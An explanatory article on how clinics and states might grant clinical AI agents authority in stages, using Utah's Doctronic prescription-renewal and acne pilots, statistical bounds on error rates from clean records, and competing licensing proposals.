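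The researchers should state in advance what results would change their minds. Patel and colleagues do this for their claim that ordinary leaderboards are a poor guide to new tasks. For the claim to hold, rankings on familiar and new tasks must, among other things, correlate below 0.85 in at least two of three kinds of comparison. In the renewal study, if exam scores predicted severe errors nearly as well as the more expensive tests, clinics would have good reason to keep using exams.

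### What exams are still good for

Exams are a quick way to rule out systems that lack basic knowledge. If a model often fails to recognise that lisinopril can raise potassium, a clinic has little reason to spend months testing it with patients. A low score is more informative here than a high one, unless the model lost marks for formatting.

Test questions can also cover facts that rarely matter in live use. The Utah trial includes 192 medicines, so its 2,317 requests averaged only about 12 per medicine. Doctors could write 20 questions about each medicine, covering interactions, blood tests and reasons to stop taking it. These 3,840 questions would test knowledge of uncommon drugs long before the clinic had seen enough patients who take them.

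The same questions would be useful after an update. If a new version got the questions about blood thinners wrong, the clinic could keep the old version while it investigated. If the agent renewed the wrong drug, a few direct questions could show whether it lacked the knowledge. If it answered them correctly, the clinic would need to look for the cause in the record, the tools and the agent's instructions.

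## Supervised practice before independent practice

After a new doctor passes the exam, a senior colleague checks all of the doctor's work, then less of it as the doctor's record with real patients grows. A clinic can introduce a renewal agent the same way, giving it a little more authority each time its results justify the increase. The clinic then doesn't have to base the whole decision on one test, and it can take authority back.

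### Four stages of authority

A silent trial is the safest way to start. The agent receives live requests and writes down what it would do, while doctors handle the same requests without seeing its decisions. The clinic then compares the agent's decisions with the doctors'. The agent can't harm anyone or influence the doctors, but it also can't ask patients anything, so a silent trial mostly tests how well it reads records.

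In the next stage, the agent talks to patients and prepares renewals, and a doctor approves or rejects each one before it goes to the pharmacy. This gives evidence about the whole job, although doctors will miss some errors and reject some good decisions.

After that, the agent works unsupervised, sending renewals to the pharmacy itself, and a doctor checks them later. If the doctor checks every renewal within a day, they still find a serious fault quickly. Finding one takes much longer if the doctor reviews only a random 10% of renewals. Each severe error then has a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample, so on average the doctor would miss nine before catching one.

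Finally, the clinic can check the agent's work only occasionally but keep it within fixed limits, for example by restricting it to patients who have had a normal blood test in the past year.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a similar scale with five levels. At A0 the system only provides information, and at A4 it manages care and adapts as it goes. The most important boundary lies between A2, where a person authorises each action, and A3, where the system may act without approval for the particular case. They assign a level to each combination of task and action, so an agent could have A3 authority to renew lisinopril but only advisory (A1) authority over dose changes. A written safety case would link each level to evidence from that deployment, and the clinic would reduce or suspend the authority if the conditions that justified it no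 longer held. Liu and Liu say A1 or A2 may remain the right level, and they don't treat A4 as the goal. They acknowledge that researchers still need to check whether different people would classify the same system in the same way.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose an agent has handled *n* renewals without a severe error. If its true rate of severe errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

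(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Renewals without a severe error | Upper bound on the severe error rate | Severe errors per 10,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The 1.2% is an upper bound, so an agent with 250 clean cases may well have a far lower failure rate. Other evidence, such as a silent trial, may give good reason to think it does, but the 250 cases alone can't rule out a rate of 1.2%.

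At the pace of Utah's trial, which had 2,317 requests in nine months, it would take nearly ten years to reach the 30,000 cases needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000. A single severe error would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the clinic would need about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000.

The formula also assumes that reviewers would notice every severe error. If they catch only a share *c* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*cn*). If they catch half and find none in 250 cases, the severe error rate could still be as high as 2.4%. If the 250 decisions come from 50 patients who each renew five drugs, they aren't independent, because a misunderstanding about one patient's kidneys could affect all five renewals.

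### When the model or the patients change

A clean record is evidence about a particular version of the agent, working with particular tools and patients. If a clinic has 3,000 clean cases but installed a new model after the first 2,900, it has only 100 cases from the new one. The older cases are still relevant if the change was small, but the formula doesn't measure how relevant. A cautious clinic would run the new version silently beside the old one, then return it to full review for a while.

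Minor adjustments can matter as much as a new model. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals because physicians had judged some of its referrals too cautious. That might benefit patients, but the adjusted system would approve cases that the earlier one had sent to a doctor, and it has no record of acting alone on those cases. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, has a broader concern that she calls "scope creep". She warned in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* that vendors may make significant changes to an accepted tool without facing the scrutiny it first received.

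The error rate can also rise when the patients change but the agent doesn't. Suppose the agent makes severe errors for 0.1% of ordinary patients and 2% of patients with kidney disease. If 5% of patients have kidney disease, the overall rate is about 0.2%. If the clinic starts serving an older population and that share rises to 30%, the overall rate more than triples to 0.67%. People who volunteer for an early trial may also differ from those who come later. A May 2026 memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists this unknown self-selection as a reason why nobody can yet describe the safety of AI renewals with confidence.

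### Utah's prescription renewal pilot

Utah has the best-documented attempt to widen an AI system's clinical authority in stages. The state and Doctronic signed the terms in October 2025, and they appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months while Doctronic's system renewed prescriptions for 192 listed drugs, including lisinopril.

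Patients verify their identity and photograph their prescription label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests.

The agreement set out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before a renewal reaches the pharmacy.
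2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals itself and physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Accounts of these phases differ. Medical Economics reported in January 2026 that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, but the signed agreement set the threshold at 250 patients in total. The state later changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the office's approval. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of all of them.

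The new rule is a clear improvement, because under the original one, 250 patients spread over 192 drugs could have left many drugs with no cases. But drugs in the same group can still carry very different risks. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, and the class for preventing blood clots includes aspirin as well as the much riskier apixaban and rivaroxaban. If the state uses these classes as its groups, the AI could be allowed to renew apixaban unsupervised largely because of its record with aspirin. Even 250 cases of apixaban alone without a severe error would not rule out a severe error rate of 1.2%.

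The office has proposed tighter rules for some of these drugs. Its memo recommends that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel answer questions about bleeding before every renewal, see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The state has also removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list.

The evidence available before the launch came from 500 urgent-care consultations, in a study co-written by both of Doctronic's founders. The system agreed with clinicians on the treatment plan in 99.2% of cases and on the leading diagnosis in 81%. A silent trial on renewal requests, the work the system was launched to do, would have been more relevant.

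### What the 91% and 97% measure

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages that Fierce Healthcare reports would look like this:

| Outcome | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, and the first physician agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, the first physician wants more information, and a second physician approves | about 43 |
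| AI recommends renewal, and neither physician approves | about 22 |
| AI refers the request, and the physician agrees | 193 |
| AI refers the request, and the physician finds this too cautious | 87 |

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The 97% figure counts a recommendation as appropriate if either the first or the second physician approved it.

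The second physician reviewed only the renewals the first had questioned, so a second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Two physicians who each approved 80% of renewals at random would produce an agreement rate of 96%. To estimate agreement fairly, the company would also need second opinions on some renewals the first physician had approved.

The most important cases for unsupervised operation are the 65 or so per 1,000 that the AI would have renewed but for which the first physician wanted more information. TechTarget reports that this could mean laboratory results, which a doctor would want for the man with the two-year-old potassium test. The second physician considered most of these renewals acceptable. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that none of the disagreements it had received carried more than a "minor-to-moderate"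 risk. The office knew of no serious safety incidents, but a doctor had authorised every request.

All the reviewers in the five-month results were Doctronic's own physicians. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the original design for lacking an independent evaluation, which the state has since begun. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. That is encouraging, but people who see the same incomplete record can all reach the same wrong conclusion.

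The record is often incomplete, because Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received but not their laboratory results. The office admits in its memo that these gaps matter most for long-term conditions. It argues that the risk is still modest, partly because doctors and telehealth services also often renew prescriptions with little information, and partly because the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The second claim is hard to accept, because doctors commonly check potassium and kidney function in patients who take lisinopril, and the office proposes a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone in the same memo.

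The office decided that Doctronic should encourage but not require patients to share their health records or accept a free telehealth visit. A requirement could exclude the patients who most need the service. The memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its main clinical objection was that every renewal requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works.

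The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They also objected that 11 of the 14 board members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. The board's role is advisory, so it couldn't stop the pilot on its own.

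The officials' reply reasonably defends the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases, when nobody will assess the patient before the drug is dispensed. The state says Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety". The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. The American College of Physicians wants the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is clear, independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective.

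The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the office. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that in early November, a year after the parties signed the agreement, a practitioner still authorised every request.

Another Utah renewal pilot, run by Legion Health, does have numerical pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce requires agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's agreement rate, whether 91% or 97%, would miss the first mark if agreement is calculated comparably in both pilots.

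### Acne treatment

In October 2026, Utah approved three more health AI pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One of them, from Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because it diagnoses patients and starts new treatments.

A patient with acne scans their face with an app and answers questions about their medical history. The AI rates the acne and chooses from eight approved topical treatments. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) reports that doctors review the first 100 prescriptions before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 400 patients, the AI submits prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor reviews at least 10% each month. The service is therefore allowed to prescribe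 without direct oversight only after it gets through the first stage.

According to the state's FAQ, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in that stage. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops". These are rules that block or refer certain patients, including anyone who is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne. The FAQ describes this as a record over hundreds of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 100. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full review.

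After 100 cases without a severe error, the true rate of severe errors could still be 3%. That would be alarming for blood thinners, but it's more acceptable for creams whose side effects, according to Nolla's chief executive, are limited to local irritation and dryness. The hard stops are a more serious concern. If only ten of the first 100 patients should trigger one, the AI could catch all ten and still have a true miss rate of about a quarter (1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%). The state could learn much more by separately testing the AI on several hundred invented patients who should all trigger a hard stop.

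The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming legal liability for harm caused by the AI's output. The state learned to require this from the Doctronic pilot. In a May memo, it had found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice, and it proposed removing that clause.

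### Should states license clinical AI?

Utah's pilots are temporary exceptions to its rules. Several groups now want permanent rules, and they disagree about what a state would be licensing.

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model law that treats an AI company as a new kind of health care provider. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes version 2.1. A company would first receive a two-year provisional licence, then a full licence once its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state didn't decide on the provisional licence within 90 days, the company would get it automatically by swearing that it met the requirements. Other licensing boards couldn't restrict the service, and major limits on its scope would need a two-thirds vote of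 an advisory board. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa.

There is a serious case for such a law. Delay harms patients who have no doctor, and existing boards consist largely of professionals who might lose work to AI. A deadline prevents regulators from blocking a good system by doing nothing. The company would also take on duties to its patients, because the law would recognise a provider–patient relationship. But Nonalgorithmic points out that the proposal also serves AI companies' interests, for instance by capping some damages for companies in a state sandbox.

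The model law's performance standard is sensible but hard to apply. Suppose doctors make one severe error per 2,000 renewals. To rule out a higher rate for the AI, a regulator could require 6,000 renewals without a severe error. An AI with the same error rate as the doctors would have only a 5% chance of passing, while one with a tenth of their rate would pass about 74% of the time. A larger study could allow for a few errors and judge both systems more fairly, but somebody would first have to measure how often doctors make severe errors.

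Others propose a licence modelled on a doctor's career. TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI tools increasingly function like clinicians and need common standards of readiness. Utah's slides for its medical board list four long-term options as hypotheses for discussion. In one, federal regulators would evaluate a system's training, and the state would then monitor it through a "digital residency" and continue to enforce standards. The other three are physician collaboration, formal clinical trials and oversight throughout a system's life.

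The American Medical Association opposes giving AI a licence to practise medicine, but it doesn't oppose every kind of authorisation. Under its October 2026 framework, AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, leads with the same principle. Nonalgorithmic quotes a footnote that defines "licensure" as permission for a system to work in a defined clinical capacity. A state could therefore authorise an AI to renew prescriptions for blood pressure drugs without treating it as a doctor. Liu and Liu assign authority similarly, one task at a time.

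### Utah's draft law

Utah published its own proposal on 24 November 2026, for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains its three classes of clinical AI:

- **Assistive** systems take no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to.
- **Directive** systems act before a provider reviews the case, under an approved written protocol.
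- **Integrated autonomous** systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

For review to be meaningful, a licensed provider must evaluate each output for the specific patient before it reaches them, and must have the authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes five practices: checking only a sample of outputs, checking them only after they reach patients, confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete, letting an output proceed unless the clinician stops it, and giving the clinician too many cases to judge or too little time or information to judge them.

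Under this definition, Doctronic's second and third phases include no meaningful review. Its first phase could qualify only if the physicians have enough time and information. A doctor who approves a lisinopril renewal without seeing any blood test results might not meet the standard, even though the state calls the phase full physician review.

Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Anyone who controls such a system, including its developer, could be sued for malpractice as a health care provider. Hospitals would also have to record the version of each tool they run and the patients they use it on, making it easier to tell when an old safety record no longer applies. The office describes the text as "not set in stone".

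The proposals ask for very different evidence before an AI system may act without a clinician's approval in each case:

| Approach | What the state authorises | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic agreement, as amended | Renewal of listed drugs | 250 reviewed prescriptions per drug group and state approval |
| Acne pilot | Diagnosis of acne and a choice of eight treatments | At least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops |
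| Cicero Institute model law | A company as a health care provider | State approval, or a sworn statement if the state misses its deadline; later, performance at the level of a prudent human provider |
| Physician-style licence in Utah's slides | An AI system, much like a doctor | Evaluated training and a monitored residency |
| American Medical Association framework | A defined clinical function | Evidence beforehand and good performance afterwards |
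| Utah draft law | Directive or autonomous use under a temporary agreement | Whatever the agreement specifies |

The model law's sworn statement is the weakest of these requirements, because a company could start treating patients before anyone outside it had examined the evidence. The medical association's principle is stricter, but a regulator would still have to turn it into numbers. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that nobody yet knows whether 95% accuracy is good enough for an AI system that detects sepsis. The required accuracy has to depend on the task, since a 5% error rate is much more dangerous for apixaban than for an acne cream.
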